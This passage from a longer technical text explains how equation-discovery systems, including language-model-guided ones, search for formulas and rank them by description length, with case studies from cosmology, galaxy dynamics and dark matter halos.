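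The k ln n code gives every symbol in a formula the same length, whether it is an addition or a sine. The total also doesn't depend on how the symbols are arranged. The formulas sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) and sin(x₀) + sin(x₁) both have five nodes and four distinct symbols, so both have a code length of 5 ln 4 ≈ 6.93 nats, even though a physicist would expect the sum far more often than the nested sine.

The Bayesian machine scientist, which Guimera and colleagues published in 2020, takes its prior from 4,080 expressions on Wikipedia pages about equations named after people. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) explains how it works. The program counts how often each operator occurs in a formula and computes the prior from those counts, with weights fitted to the collection. It makes random changes to an expression tree and accepts or rejects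 each change according to the prior and the fit to the data. Without data, it produces formulas that resemble those in the collection.

Guimera and colleagues tested the program on synthetic data, to see whether it recovered the formula that generated them, and on Nikuradse's 1933 measurements of friction in rough pipes. They reported that its models were accurate in both settings and predicted new data better than existing methods did. Other researchers can replace the prior. For example, the 2023 study adapted the program to adsorption, in which molecules stick to a surface, and used a new prior written for that field.

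A prior based only on operator counts still cannot distinguish the nested sine from the sum of sines. Bartlett and colleagues therefore made the probability of each symbol depend on the symbol above it in the tree. They used an n-gram model, a simple language model that estimates probabilities by counting short sequences, and trained it on 161 equations: 100 from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, 20 from other physics textbooks and 41 from Wikipedia. When a combination never occurs in these equations, the model uses the frequency of shorter ones, so an unfamiliar formula still gets some probability. Adding the symbol two levels up changed the probabilities much less, and they left it out.

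They compared this prior with the uniform code on five standard test formulas, adding noise with half the standard deviation of the formula's own values. The program tried every formula of up to eight nodes, so any failure came from the ranking and not from the search. The uniform code usually did best:

- **√x:** The uniform code picked the right formula every time. With the learned prior it often came third, and x^θ₀ was frequently second. Variables raised to a power are probably more common than square roots in the 161 equations.
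- **1.57 + 2.43x and 1.3 + 0.13√x:** The uniform code again did best. The learned prior recovered only the straight line, and needed about 10,000 points to do so.
- **−2.13 + 0.13 sin(x):** Both priors recovered the formula almost every time.
- **213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)):** The learned prior needed fewer points. This curve rises quickly and then levels off, a shape with many uses in science.

On the supernovae the learned prior gave the more plausible results. Replacing the k ln n term, and nothing else, produced a completely different top four:

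| Rank | Uniform over symbols | Learned from 161 equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₀x^x | x(2x + 1/x)/θ₀ |
| 2 | θ₀^(x^θ₁) | (2x² + 1/x)/θ₀ |
| 3 | θ₀θ₁^(−x) | (x² + 2x)/θ₀ |
| 4 | θ₀x^(x^θ₁) | θ₀ + θ₁x³ |

The expression x^x is short, but it almost never appears in empirical laws. With the learned prior, it drops out of the top four, and the standard law rises to fourth place, 1.72 nats behind the leader. The standard law was not among the 161 equations, so the model had not memorized it. The law's higher rank isn't new evidence from the supernovae, because both rankings use the same measurements.

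The learned ranking also partly reflects notation. The leading formula is (2x² + 1)/θ₀, but the operator set has no symbol for the number 1, so the program has to build 1 from x and 1/x. Under the prior, dividing that formula by a constant also adds 0.41 nats less to the description length than multiplying it by a constant. Bartlett and colleagues say another collection of equations could reverse this preference. When they changed the prior on the constants as well, the top formula became θ₀^(1/(θ₁ + 2x)), which they found unappealing. They suspect that their model assigns too much probability to unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts.

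### A language model's probabilities

Neural language models can use more of a formula as context than n-gram models can. *Distilling Wikipedia mathematical knowledge into neural network models* (2021) describes a way to extract mathematical expressions from Wikipedia and uses a network trained on them to guide symbolic regression. The guided search recovered more expressions from data and produced fewer invalid ones.

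A network that only proposes candidate formulas affects which ones the program tries. Bartlett and colleagues note that programs of this type typically then choose the candidate with the best fit, so the network's probabilities don't affect the final ranking. To use these probabilities as a prior, one would add up −ln p over the symbols of each formula, where p is the probability the network gives a symbol given the symbols before it.

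Such a score would strongly favor famous equations. If a five-symbol formula appeared so often in a network's training data that the network gave each symbol a probability of 0.9, the formula's description length would be 0.53 nats. Under the k ln n code, a formula with five nodes and four distinct symbols has a length of 6.93 nats. The shorter length would be reasonable if the aim were to guess which formula is true, since famous equations have often survived many tests. But it would not show whether the system had derived the formula from the data. Measuring what is new in a formula requires a separate calculation of its conditional description length given existing knowledge.

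### Plausible laws and familiar laws

A prior learned from known science gives plausible laws shorter descriptions because they resemble laws that scientists already have. In tests by Bartlett and colleagues, such a prior helped with the saturating curve and removed x^x from the supernova ranking, but it also pushed the correct √x down to third place. If the expansion of the universe did follow x^x, the learned prior would delay the discovery of that law.

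The delay is finite as long as the prior gives every formula some probability. A formula that starts out 1,000 times less probable than its rival needs an advantage of 6.9 nats from the data to become equally probable. That is a small amount when measurements are plentiful and precise, but with 32 rough ones it can decide the result, as the choice of notation did for the chronometers.

An auditor can test how much a result depends on the prior by re-ranking the formulas under several priors and operator sets, all chosen before seeing the data. After an exhaustive search, changing the prior takes little computation, because the program has already fitted every formula and only the description length of each formula's form changes. If a formula ranks first under only one of the priors, as x^x does on the supernova data, its rank is not good evidence of a law.

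## How equation-discovery systems search for short formulas and choose among them

Most equation-discovery programs fit only a small share of the formulas they could write. Cranmer (2023) notes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* that symbolic regression is NP-hard even for data with few variables, so researchers don't expect any method to be fast in every case. The programs therefore rely on shortcuts, and they differ in how they measure simplicity.

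### Systems before language models

BACON, a program from the late 1970s, looked for a combination of the measured quantities that stayed constant. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. It then treated the result as a new quantity and repeated the process. Kepler's third law takes three steps, with D as a planet's distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) and P as its period in years:

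| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law from the planets' distances from the sun (D) and their orbital periods (P). D and P rise together, so the program divided D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplied the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplied those and got D³/P², which is constant. BACON had no score for simplicity, but it reached formulas that needed fewer steps first. According to Cranmer, BACON and its successors found a variety of simple physical laws, but from idealized data.

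Genetic programming, which became popular in the 1990s, copes better with noise. It keeps a population of formulas and improves them by a process modeled on natural selection. Eureqa made the method practical for working scientists, though it is now proprietary and few of them use it. PySR, Cranmer's open-source program, repeats these steps:

1. It draws a few formulas at random from the population and usually picks the one with the best score.
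2. It changes a copy of that formula, for example by replacing a + with a ×, or swaps branches between two formulas.
3. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population.
4. After many such rounds, the program simplifies the formulas algebraically and adjusts their constants to fit the data.

PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because a useless formula can be one step away from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but changing one symbol turns it into x·x − x·y. By default, PySR measures complexity by counting nodes. Users can change this measure, and Cranmer argues that they should, because a function that is routine in particle physics may be very unusual in fluid dynamics. During the search, PySR penalizes formulas whose size is already common in the population, which keeps both short and long formulas in the search. It returns the most accurate formula it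 has found at each size.

SINDy, which researchers use mainly for differential equations, starts from a fixed list of possible terms. For a falling object with velocity v, the list might contain 1, v, v² and sin v. The program fits the acceleration as a weighted sum of these terms, drops those with small weights and refits the rest. With air resistance, it should keep only the constant and v². Simplicity here means having few terms. The method is fast, but it cannot find a term that is missing from the list.

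AI Feynman used ideas from physics to break a problem into smaller ones. It first combined variables according to their units, which often reduced their number. It then trained a neural network on the data and used it to look for symmetries. If adding the same amount to x₁ and x₂ left the output unchanged, only their difference mattered, so one variable could replace two. If the function was a sum or product of parts that shared no variables, the program could solve each part separately. A later version ranked the results by description length.

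### Language models as authors and planners

Language models can propose formulas using scientific knowledge from their training text. In LLM-SR, the model writes an equation as a short piece of code with unspecified constants, a numerical optimizer fits the constants, and the model then revises its better attempts. In SR-Scientist, the model also writes and runs its own code to analyze the data, and it tests and revises equations over many steps. Both systems search only the forms of equation that the model proposes.

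Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, compared several roles for a language model in equation discovery. In their own design, LLM-PySR, the model only plans the search. It reads a description of the problem and the results of earlier rounds, then chooses variables, transformations, operators and limits on formula size. PySR searches within these settings, and the system keeps formulas according to fixed numerical criteria. In two other versions, the model either wrote the equations itself or selected which of PySR's candidates to keep.

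On 74 physics equations, LLM-PySR had the best accuracy, the share of predictions within 10% of the true value. It used 4.1% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that LLM-SR needed. The other designs failed on some of seven harder problems. Models that wrote equations themselves were almost perfect on familiar forms but did very badly on unusual ones for bacterial growth and for stress in materials. The model that only judged candidates did poorly on one oscillator problem, apparently because it could not tell apart formulas with slightly different errors. The 74 equations come from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, so the models may have remembered some of them, a problem that a later section discusses.

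Xie and colleagues also applied LLM-PySR to lithium-ion batteries, where nobody knows the true equation. It returned

log₁₀ N = 3.208 − 9.535d + 4.475 |0.0411 − d|,

where N is the number of cycles a battery lasts and d measures how far its discharge curve shifts between cycles 10 and 100. Below d = 0.0411 ampere-hours, each further shift of 0.01 cuts the predicted life by about 28%. Above it, the same shift cuts it by about 11%. On 40 batteries kept out of the search, the formula explained 83% of the variance in log₁₀ N. It is short and accurate, but the sudden change of slope is an empirical breakpoint that the program fitted to the data.

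### How often a search misses the best formula

Genetic programming is not guaranteed to explore the whole space of formulas in a reasonable time (*Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search*, 2021). In *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024), Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues measured how often it fails. They used Nikuradse's measurements of friction in rough pipes and 2,696 measurements of acceleration in galaxies. They fitted every distinct formula with up to 10 nodes and up to 12 nodes to each dataset, so they knew the best possible result. They then ran a simple genetic program 50 times under each limit.

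| Data and size limit | Measure of fit | Best formula that exists | Best found in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipes, 10 nodes | Squared error | 0.00270 | 0.00480 |
| Pipes, 12 nodes | Squared error | 0.00146 | 0.00201 |
| Galaxies, 10 nodes | Log-likelihood | 1002.34 | 1000.66 |
| Galaxies, 12 nodes | Log-likelihood | 1013.24 | 1001.65 |

(A lower squared error is better, and so is a higher log-likelihood.)

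No run found the best formula in any of the four cases. For the galaxies, the best 12-node formula encodes the data in 11.6 fewer nats than the best one the program found. Allowing the program 20 nodes raised its best log-likelihood to only 1007.08, so its longer formulas still fitted less well than the best 12-node one. Operon, a more advanced genetic program, came closer on the pipe data but also missed the best formula at both node limits.

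Much of the search was repeated work. On the pipe data, only 10 to 20% of the formulas that a run visited were distinct after simplification. Under the tighter limits, about half of the formulas in each generation were complicated ways of writing a constant. Drawing formulas at random from the list of distinct ones took about a tenth as many tries to reach the same success rate. But this comparison favors the random draws because it leaves out the work of building the list and fitting each formula thoroughly. For the galaxy data, the fitting alone took about five days on 320 processor cores.

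The description length of a reported formula is therefore only an upper limit on the shortest possible description length. This weakens any claim that the formula is the best description of a regularity in the data, but not the evidence that the regularity exists, since the length of a message doesn't depend on how Alice found it.

### What exhaustive search adds

The exhaustive search by Bartlett and colleagues avoids this problem. Their program first works out which tree shapes are possible. With four nodes, each taking zero, one or two arguments, there are 81 combinations, but only four of them form a complete tree. It then fills each shape with every suitable combination of symbols. The cosmological search used eight symbols and allowed up to ten nodes, which gives about 5.2 million valid trees.

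Many of these trees represent the same function. Because θ₀ is adjustable, θ₀x and x/θ₀ can fit any data equally well, and θ₀ + θ₁ + x is a longer way of writing θ₀ + x. Removing the duplicates that the program could recognize left 134,234 functions, of which 119,861 had constants to fit. Kronberger and colleagues later used a better method of recognizing equivalent formulas and, with essentially the same symbols and size limit, were left with 80,407, including a few duplicates.

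An exhaustive list of formulas shows what other programs have missed. Bartlett and colleagues ran PySR on the noiseless bell-curve data for ten hours on 24 processor cores. It did not find the right form, and its results were the same after five hours as after ten, so more time would probably not have helped. Operon, which Desmond later added to the comparison, found the bell curve, but in a version with 11 nodes instead of seven. On the 32 cosmic chronometer measurements, PySR matched the best possible formulas only up to six nodes.

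The list also includes formulas that are not on the Pareto front. The standard law for the expansion of the universe is only the 829th most accurate formula on the chronometer data, even with its exponent free to vary. PySR keeps only the most accurate formula at each size, so it would discard this law before any selection criterion could choose it.

The computing time for exhaustive search grows exponentially with formula size. Desmond puts a typical run at about 200 processor-hours for formulas with up to ten nodes. The method has so far handled only one input variable.

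Description length can show how far such a search needs to go. On the chronometer data, the shortest description found uses the formula θ₀x² and takes 16.39 nats. Any formula that could fit those data needs at least three distinct symbols, so a formula with 15 nodes takes at least 15 ln 3 = 16.48 nats to write down, and no formula that long can have a shorter description, however well it fits. The search stopped at ten nodes, so formulas with 11 to 14 nodes remain unchecked. To beat θ₀x², an 11-node formula would have to encode its constants and residuals in less than 4.31 nats, compared with 10.89 for θ₀x².

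### Paying for the number of formulas tried

A program that tries enough formulas will find some that fit by luck. Suppose each wrong formula has a probability of at most 2^(−b) of saving b bits on the data. Then the probability that at least one of N wrong formulas saves that much is at most N × 2^(−b).

The bits that state the formula compensate for these extra chances, as with the equal-length codewords for 5.2 million formulas discussed earlier. If only the 134,234 unique functions need codewords, each codeword shortens from 22.3 bits to 17. The k ln n term adds fewer than 17 bits for short formulas, such as 7.9 bits for θ₀x².

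That term leaves out the length of the list and the choice of symbols, so it doesn't cover the whole search. For θ₀x², stating the length (up to ten), the number of distinct symbols (up to eight) and which three they are would add ln 10 + ln 8 + ln 56 = 8.4 nats. An auditor should include these extra nats when judging whether a saving could be luck.

The number of bits counted for choosing a formula must reflect every formula the program could have reached, including those it never evaluated. A genetic run in the 2024 study evaluated at most 25,000 formulas, and identifying one of 25,000 takes 14.6 bits. That figure is too low because the program chose later formulas according to how well earlier ones fitted, so other data would have led it to a different 25,000. A similar problem arises in LLM-PySR, where the language model revises the operator set after seeing results. Stating which of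 20 available operators the model selected can take up to 20 bits, which k ln n does not include.

AIC and BIC add no penalty for a formula's form, so a program can improve either score by trying more forms with the same number of constants.

### Testing the criteria on known formulas

Soltani and colleagues tested how well the criteria distinguish a true formula from overfitted ones. They used seven formulas that are common in tests of genetic programming. For each formula, they generated 100 random points and added noise with a standard deviation one tenth that of the formula's values. They made rival formulas by replacing a random part of the true formula with a random expression and fitting the constants, until they had 100 with a lower training error than the true formula. They then ranked all the candidates by each criterion. The table gives the true formula's rank, where 1 is best.

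| Criterion | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ | f₇ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5.14 |
| BIC | 7 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 6.00 |
| Corrected AIC | 11 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 7.42 |
| AIC | 13 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 4 | 8.85 |
| Bootstrap estimate | 13 | 48 | 33 | 20 | 7 | 27 | 74 | 31.71 |
| Training error | 77 | 86 | 91 | 77 | 26 | 21 | 54 | 61.71 |

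The bootstrap estimates a formula's error by refitting the formula to many artificial copies of the data. It took far more computation than the other criteria and did much worse than MDL or BIC.

Any penalty for complexity was much better than none, but no criterion ranked the true formula first on any of the seven functions. MDL had the best mean rank, although BIC ranked the true formula higher on four functions (f₁, f₄, f₅ and f₇). A difference of 0.86 places in mean rank over seven functions is too small to show that MDL is better at finding the true form. The evidence for MDL is stronger on prediction, since its top-ranked formulas had the lowest or nearly the lowest test error on six of the seven functions.

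On f₆, a ratio of polynomials in two variables, MDL ranked the true formula higher than any other criterion did. But it also favored formulas too short to capture the shape of the data, so its top choices predicted less well than the larger formulas that the bootstrap estimate selected.

Every rival had a lower training error than the true formula, so ranking by training error should have put the true formula last, at 101. Its mean rank was instead 61.71, possibly because the researchers refitted the true formula's constants to the noisy data before the final ranking.

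Two features of the test favored strong penalties. Soltani and colleagues gave AIC, BIC and MDL the true noise level, which is rarely known for real data. Every competing formula had also been selected for overfitting, so there were few very simple formulas that an overly strong penalty could wrongly favor.

### Why real data gave a less clear result

Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression Using Genetic Programming*, found no criterion that worked reliably. They ran PySR on 20 real data sets and measured how closely each criterion's ranking of the formulas matched their ranking by test error. Criteria that mainly reward accuracy often led to overfitting, and those that reward simplicity could lead to underfitting. PySR's own score was sometimes helpful but unstable.

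Soltani and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Real data may not have the independent, bell-shaped errors that the criteria assume, and PySR produces a different mix of candidates from the rival formulas they deliberately overfitted. A PySR run also returns very short formulas, so a criterion that penalizes complexity too heavily has more chances to pick one that is too simple.

A larger study helps separate these explanations. In *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions*, Kronberger, de França and colleagues (2026) ran a genetic program 100 times on each of 34 synthetic and real problems. They estimated the noise from the residuals, as an analyst would have to do in practice. In pairwise comparisons, description length had an estimated 73.0% probability of choosing a formula with lower test error than the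 one BIC chose, and 88.8% for the same comparison with AIC. Description length can therefore work well on candidates from a genetic program, even when the noise level is unknown.

When Kronberger and colleagues added description length's penalty for the equation's form to BIC, description length outperformed the modified BIC only 51.8% of the time, which is practically a tie. Most of its advantage over ordinary BIC therefore comes from that penalty, and its more elaborate treatment of the constants adds little.

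Their results also suggest that the assumptions about errors matter. On data from a chemical distillation tower, AIC did best, explaining 95.8% of the variance in the test data, compared with 93.5% for description length. The measurements came from a time series that was shuffled before being split into training and test data, so their errors were probably not independent. If several of Ramlan and colleagues' data sets have similar problems, that could explain part of the difference.

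The two studies also differ in that Ramlan and colleagues compared whole rankings, while Kronberger and colleagues looked only at the formula each criterion ranked first. Their results may be compatible, because a criterion can rank a good formula first and still rank the rest poorly.

The formula that a selection criterion ranks first is rarely the best one available. *Learning to Rank Symbolic Expressions for Model Selection* (Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) reused the Pareto fronts from the 34 problems, which averaged about 84 formulas each. On the held-out problems, description length chose the formula with the lowest test error 8.9% of the time, compared with 4.5% for BIC and 0.8% for AIC. A random choice would do so about 1.2% of the time. A machine-learning model trained to rank the formulas reached 9.9%, but on a separate validation set it scored 8.1%, compared with 14.8%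 for description length.

Description length worked less well as the goal of the search itself. In the 2026 experiments by Kronberger and colleagues, genetic programming set to minimize it directly often settled early on short formulas that fitted the data poorly. Results were better when accuracy and length were separate goals and description length was used only to choose among the formulas with the best trade-offs between the two.

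The researchers also tried replacing length with the number of nats needed to state the formula and its constants, while keeping accuracy as a separate goal. This version had an 89.1% probability of finding a formula with a shorter total description than the ordinary search found, but its test errors were practically the same.

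## How much data it takes before the true law is the shortest description

On both cosmological data sets, dozens of formulas had shorter descriptions than the standard law for the expansion of the universe. Desmond reports that the law's description was 7.12 nats longer than that of θ₀x² on the 32 chronometer measurements, and 4.91 nats longer than that of θ₀x^x on the 1,590 supernovae.

### Why simpler formulas fit the expansion of the universe

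Astronomers date the light from a distant object by its redshift z, the fraction by which its wavelength has stretched on the way here. The growth factor x in the formulas equals 1 + z. If matter makes up a share Ω of the universe's energy today, the standard law is proportional to

1 + 3Ωz + 3Ωz² + Ωz³,

while x^x expands to

1 + z + z² + ½z³ + …

Observations of the cosmic microwave background put Ω at about 0.315, so 3Ω is close to 1 and the two series nearly agree up to the z² term. Bartlett and colleagues suggest this may be a coincidence. If matter made up half of the energy, x^x would not match the law.

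The fitted constants for the supernovae give these expansion rates, in kilometers per second per megaparsec:

| Redshift | Standard law | θ₀x^x | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.2 | 73.1 | −0.2% |
| 0.5 | 97.9 | 99.1 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 133.3 | 146.2 | +9.7% |
| 2 | 226.9 | 379.9 | +67% |

Most of the data lie below redshift 1, where the standard law and x^x are hard to tell apart. The standard law still encodes the supernova residuals in 4.33 fewer nats, but its form and constants take 9.25 more nats to encode. If each formula continued to fit as well as it does now, the standard law would become the shorter description at about 3,500 supernovae.

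That would not put the standard law first. The third-ranked formula, the exponential θ₀θ₁^(−x), stays within about 5% of the standard law out to redshift 2 and fits the current supernova data very slightly better. At redshift 4 it is roughly 50% higher, so a few measurements at that redshift would distinguish the two formulas much faster than thousands of additional nearby ones.

The same match between series doesn't explain the success of θ₀x² on the chronometers, although Desmond says it does, because x² expands to 1 + 2z + z², which starts off twice as steep. Bartlett and colleagues treat the exponent 2 as a compromise between matter, which contributes x³, and dark energy, which is constant. The compromise works because the measurements are rough. With the fitted constants, θ₀x² stays within about 10% of the curve for matter plus dark energy from redshift 0 to 2, and a typical chronometer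 measurement is uncertain by about 20%.

These data rule out many formulas. A constant expansion rate ranks 10,058th on the chronometers. When Bartlett and colleagues had the program fit the exponent in θ₀ + θ₁x^θ₂, it returned 3.08 for the chronometers and 2.73 for the supernovae, both fairly close to the theoretical value of 3. The measurements are compatible with the standard law but do not uniquely identify it.

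### How many measurements the standard law needs

Bartlett and colleagues generated 32,000 artificial chronometer measurements from the standard law and repeated the search at four levels of error to find out what data would single out that law. They then rescaled the results to smaller samples, since the description length of the residuals and the Fisher information both grow in proportion to the number of measurements.

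| Error in each measurement | Measurements needed for the standard law to rank first |
|---|---|
| 20% (roughly the present level) | about 1,000 |
| 10% | a few hundred |
| 5% | ten are enough |
| 1% | ten are enough |

With 32 measurements at 20% error, the law's 39th place is no surprise, and it is hardly evidence against the law.

The thresholds are approximate. Rescaling a large sample shows what happens on average, but a single set of ten measurements could favor another formula by luck. A measurement's weight depends on the inverse square of its error, so halving the error should help as much as taking four times as many measurements. That agrees with the first two rows of the table, but it would put the threshold at 5% error near 60 measurements instead of ten. With either threshold, improving the measurements helps more than adding others of the same quality.

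MDL picks the description that the available data justify, which may not be the law that generated them. Bartlett and colleagues call the method conservative for this reason, and argue that simpler formulas are more likely to extrapolate reasonably when data are poor. The supernova result doesn't support that argument, since x^x is already 67% too high at redshift 2 if the standard law is right.

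Before treating a law's low rank as evidence against it, an auditor can generate artificial data from the law, with the same errors and range as the real data, and check whether the search finds the law.

### Galaxies, dark matter and the early universe

Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, ran this check on a dispute about gravity. Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. The usual explanation is dark matter, but a rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), changes the laws of motion at very low accelerations. MOND predicts that the observed acceleration equals the Newtonian acceleration when both are large, and is proportional to the square root of the Newtonian acceleration when both are well below about 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². Several formulas join these two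 limits.

The search covered 22.4 million formulas of up to nine nodes and used 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. The best formula's description was 56 nats shorter than the best MOND formula's. Two formulas received more than 99% of the probability. In both, the observed acceleration levels off to a constant at the low end, which contradicts MOND.

The researchers then generated artificial data from one of the MOND formulas, keeping the accelerations and errors of the real measurements. Fifteen other formulas had shorter descriptions than the one that generated the data. The top two, which together had 84% of the probability, again leveled off at low accelerations. The search would therefore probably reach the same conclusion if MOND were true.

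This does not fully explain the result on real galaxies. The generating formula's description was only 6.3 nats longer than the winner's on its own artificial data, but it is 58 nats longer on the real data. A second set of artificial data came closer to reproducing that gap. It included the external field effect, by which MOND allows the gravity of neighboring galaxies to alter motions inside a galaxy. On this set, the description from the formula that generated the first set was 53 nats longer than the winner's. The formula that generated the second set has 59 nodes, and its description was 130 nats longer than the winner's. Desmond and colleagues conclude that the galaxy data can neither establish nor rule out a law of this kind, and that the best remedy is data covering a wider range of accelerations.

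*Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression*, from November 2025, compares its results directly with the precision of current surveys. Cosmologists usually describe the density of dark matter at distance r from the center of a galaxy cluster by the Navarro–Frenk–White (NFW) profile, θ₀/(r(θ₁ + r)²). The researchers simulated 150 clusters with this profile and calculated how much the gravity of each would distort the images of galaxies behind it. They simulated measurements at ten distances for each cluster and tried six levels of measurement error.

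- **1% and 5% error:** The NFW profile ranked first. At 5%, about 20 clusters were enough.
- **20% error:** It fell to fifth place, behind a winner with one fewer constant per cluster, θ₀/(r²(r + 1)).
- **40% and 60% error:** The same simpler formula won. Two existing surveys have typical errors of about 38% and 60%.

The true profile stayed in the top ten at every error level, so a search of current data might well rank it near the top but not first.

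Both profiles fall off as 1/r³ far from the center, but close to it the NFW density varies as 1/r and the rival's as 1/r². The researchers suggest that the outer measurements dominate the fit because their absolute errors are smaller. But they set each error to a fixed percentage of the signal, so a 10% misfit counts equally at every distance. A likelier reason is that the measurements start about 1.4 million light-years from the center and cover little of the region where the profiles differ. The rival also benefits from the choice of units, because the 1 in r + 1 stands for one unit of distance and would have to be a different constant in other units.

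Data are scarcest for inflation, a proposed burst of accelerated expansion just after the Big Bang. Theories of inflation differ in their potential, the function that gives the energy of a hypothetical field φ. Desmond explains that there are effectively three numbers to test them with, two that describe the early variations in density and an upper limit on gravitational waves. The shortest description used the potential exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which he considers unlikely to come from a sensible theory of particle physics. The well-known Starobinsky potential ranked 1,272nd, and the quadratic and quartic potentials ranked 8,697th and 10,839th. With only three numbers to fit, the ranking depends mainly on the description length the code assigns to symbols, and a different potential ranked first under a prior learned from published theories.

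### When noise hides the formula from every method

In all these cases a shorter formula wins because the data contain too little evidence against it. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) calculate how much noise it takes for this to happen by comparing the true formula with a trivial one, such as a constant, that has the highest prior probability.

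Suppose there are N measurements with noise of standard deviation s. The true formula has k adjustable constants, its values vary with standard deviation δ, and its form takes Δ nats more to state than the trivial formula's. The argument has four steps:

1. The true formula leaves residuals with variance s². A constant leaves s² + δ², because it treats the law's own variation as noise.
2. When the analyst estimates the noise from the residuals, they cost (N/2) ln(variance) nats, plus a term that is the same for both formulas. The true formula therefore saves (N/2) ln(1 + δ²/s²).
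3. It costs Δ nats more for its form and ½ ln N more for each of its k − 1 extra constants.
4. The two descriptions are equally long when

(N/2) ln(1 + δ²/s²) = Δ + ((k − 1)/2) ln N.

Above that noise level, the constant is the shorter description, and no method can justify choosing the true formula from the data alone. For example, with Δ = 10, δ = 1 and a formula that has three constants, the limit is s ≈ 1.7 for 100 measurements and s ≈ 3.5 for 400. Quadrupling the data roughly doubles the limit, so with enough data the true formula becomes the shorter description at any finite noise level.

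Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested the argument with the Bayesian machine scientist, the program whose prior comes from Wikipedia equations. They drew two formulas from that prior and generated samples of 25 to 400 points from each, with 40 data sets at each noise level. In 100-point samples from one of the formulas, the true formula always had the shortest description at low noise. Once the noise level s reached about 0.6, other formulas had shorter descriptions on some data sets, and above 2 they did on nearly all of them. Above about 3, most of the formulas the program sampled were trivial or very simple. The calculated limit was close to the point where recovery failed.

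The words "any method" in their conclusion need some care, because the limit depends on Δ and therefore on the prior. A physicist whose theory already predicts the formula would assign it a smaller Δ and could accept it at a higher noise level, though the extra support would come from the theory.

The calculation also gives only an upper limit, because some other formula may overtake the true one before the constant does. On the chronometer data the constant ranks 10,058th, so the noise there is far below the limit, yet the standard law still comes 39th. A better estimate for such cases replaces the constant with the closest simpler rival. If that rival differs from the law by a typical amount d, and the noise is known, the law needs about

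N ≈ 2Δs²/d²

measurements to win, where Δ now includes the extra cost of its constants. For a cost of 7 nats, the reported threshold of 1,000 measurements at 20% error implies a rival within about 2.4% of the standard law.

Good predictions are not enough to tell whether the search has found the true formula. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that the formula with the shortest description predicted new data about as well as the noise allowed when it was the true formula, and also when there was too much noise to find the true formula. At high noise, measurement errors are much larger than the differences between formulas, so almost any formula predicts equally well. Predictions were noticeably worse than the noise allowed only near the transition between these two cases, where the true formula had the shortest description for some data sets but not for others.

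### What the consistency theorem guarantees

A method is consistent if its answer approaches the truth as data accumulate. Grünwald describes consistency as a sanity check on MDL, which was not designed around the assumption that a true distribution exists. *Minimum complexity density estimation* (Barron and Cover, 1991) gives the classic proof that two-part codes are consistent.

In their setting, n independent measurements come from a probability distribution p. Each hypothesis q is also a distribution, made up of a formula and a description of its noise, and it takes L(q) nats to state. The relative entropy D(p‖q) is the average number of extra nats per measurement needed to encode data from p with the code for q. In a correction published later that year, Barron and Cover give the quantity at the center of the theorem, the index of resolvability, as

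Rₙ(p) = min over q of [L(q)/n + D(p‖q)].

The index measures how well a two-part code can do on average compared with a code designed for the true distribution. The theorem shows that the index also limits the error of the chosen hypothesis, so the chosen distribution converges to the true one if the index falls to zero.

Grünwald and Roos set out two conditions. Some hypotheses very close to the truth must have short enough codewords, and the sum of e^(−ηL(q)) over all hypotheses must be finite for some η below 1. The Kraft inequality guarantees a finite sum only at η = 1, so the second condition requires the codewords for complicated hypotheses to be slightly longer than a valid code needs. Any finite list of hypotheses satisfies this second condition. Later researchers found a weaker condition, which allows the complexity of the whole set of hypotheses to grow with n, but more slowly than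 n. Even then, η = 1 is not enough, which Grünwald and Roos find ironic because it is the value most in keeping with MDL.

When the true law is in the language, q can equal p, so the relative entropy is zero and the index is at most L(p)/n. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* cites the same rate for discrete sets of hypotheses. For a law that takes 20 nats to state, the index is at most 0.2 nats per measurement after 100 measurements and 0.002 after 10,000. According to *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, however, MDL's predictions before convergence can be exponentially worse than those from averaging over all hypotheses, even when every hypothesis is a coin with a different bias.

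The guarantee covers only the probabilities of measurements like those already taken. It therefore cannot help choose between θ₀x² and a grue-like rival such as θ₀g(x), which differs from θ₀x² only outside the measured range.

The theorem also applies when the true law is not in the language. As *Improved MDL Estimators Using Fiber Bundle of Local Exponential Families* (2023) states it, p can be any probability density. What happens then depends on how closely the available formulas can approximate the law:

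- **Longer formulas come ever closer to the law.** The winning formula grows as data accumulate, and the index still falls to zero. A language with polynomials but no sine would describe a pendulum's swing this way, with more and more terms.
- **No formula comes closer than some fixed distance.** The index levels off at the smallest available value of D(p‖q), and more data cannot bring it down any further.

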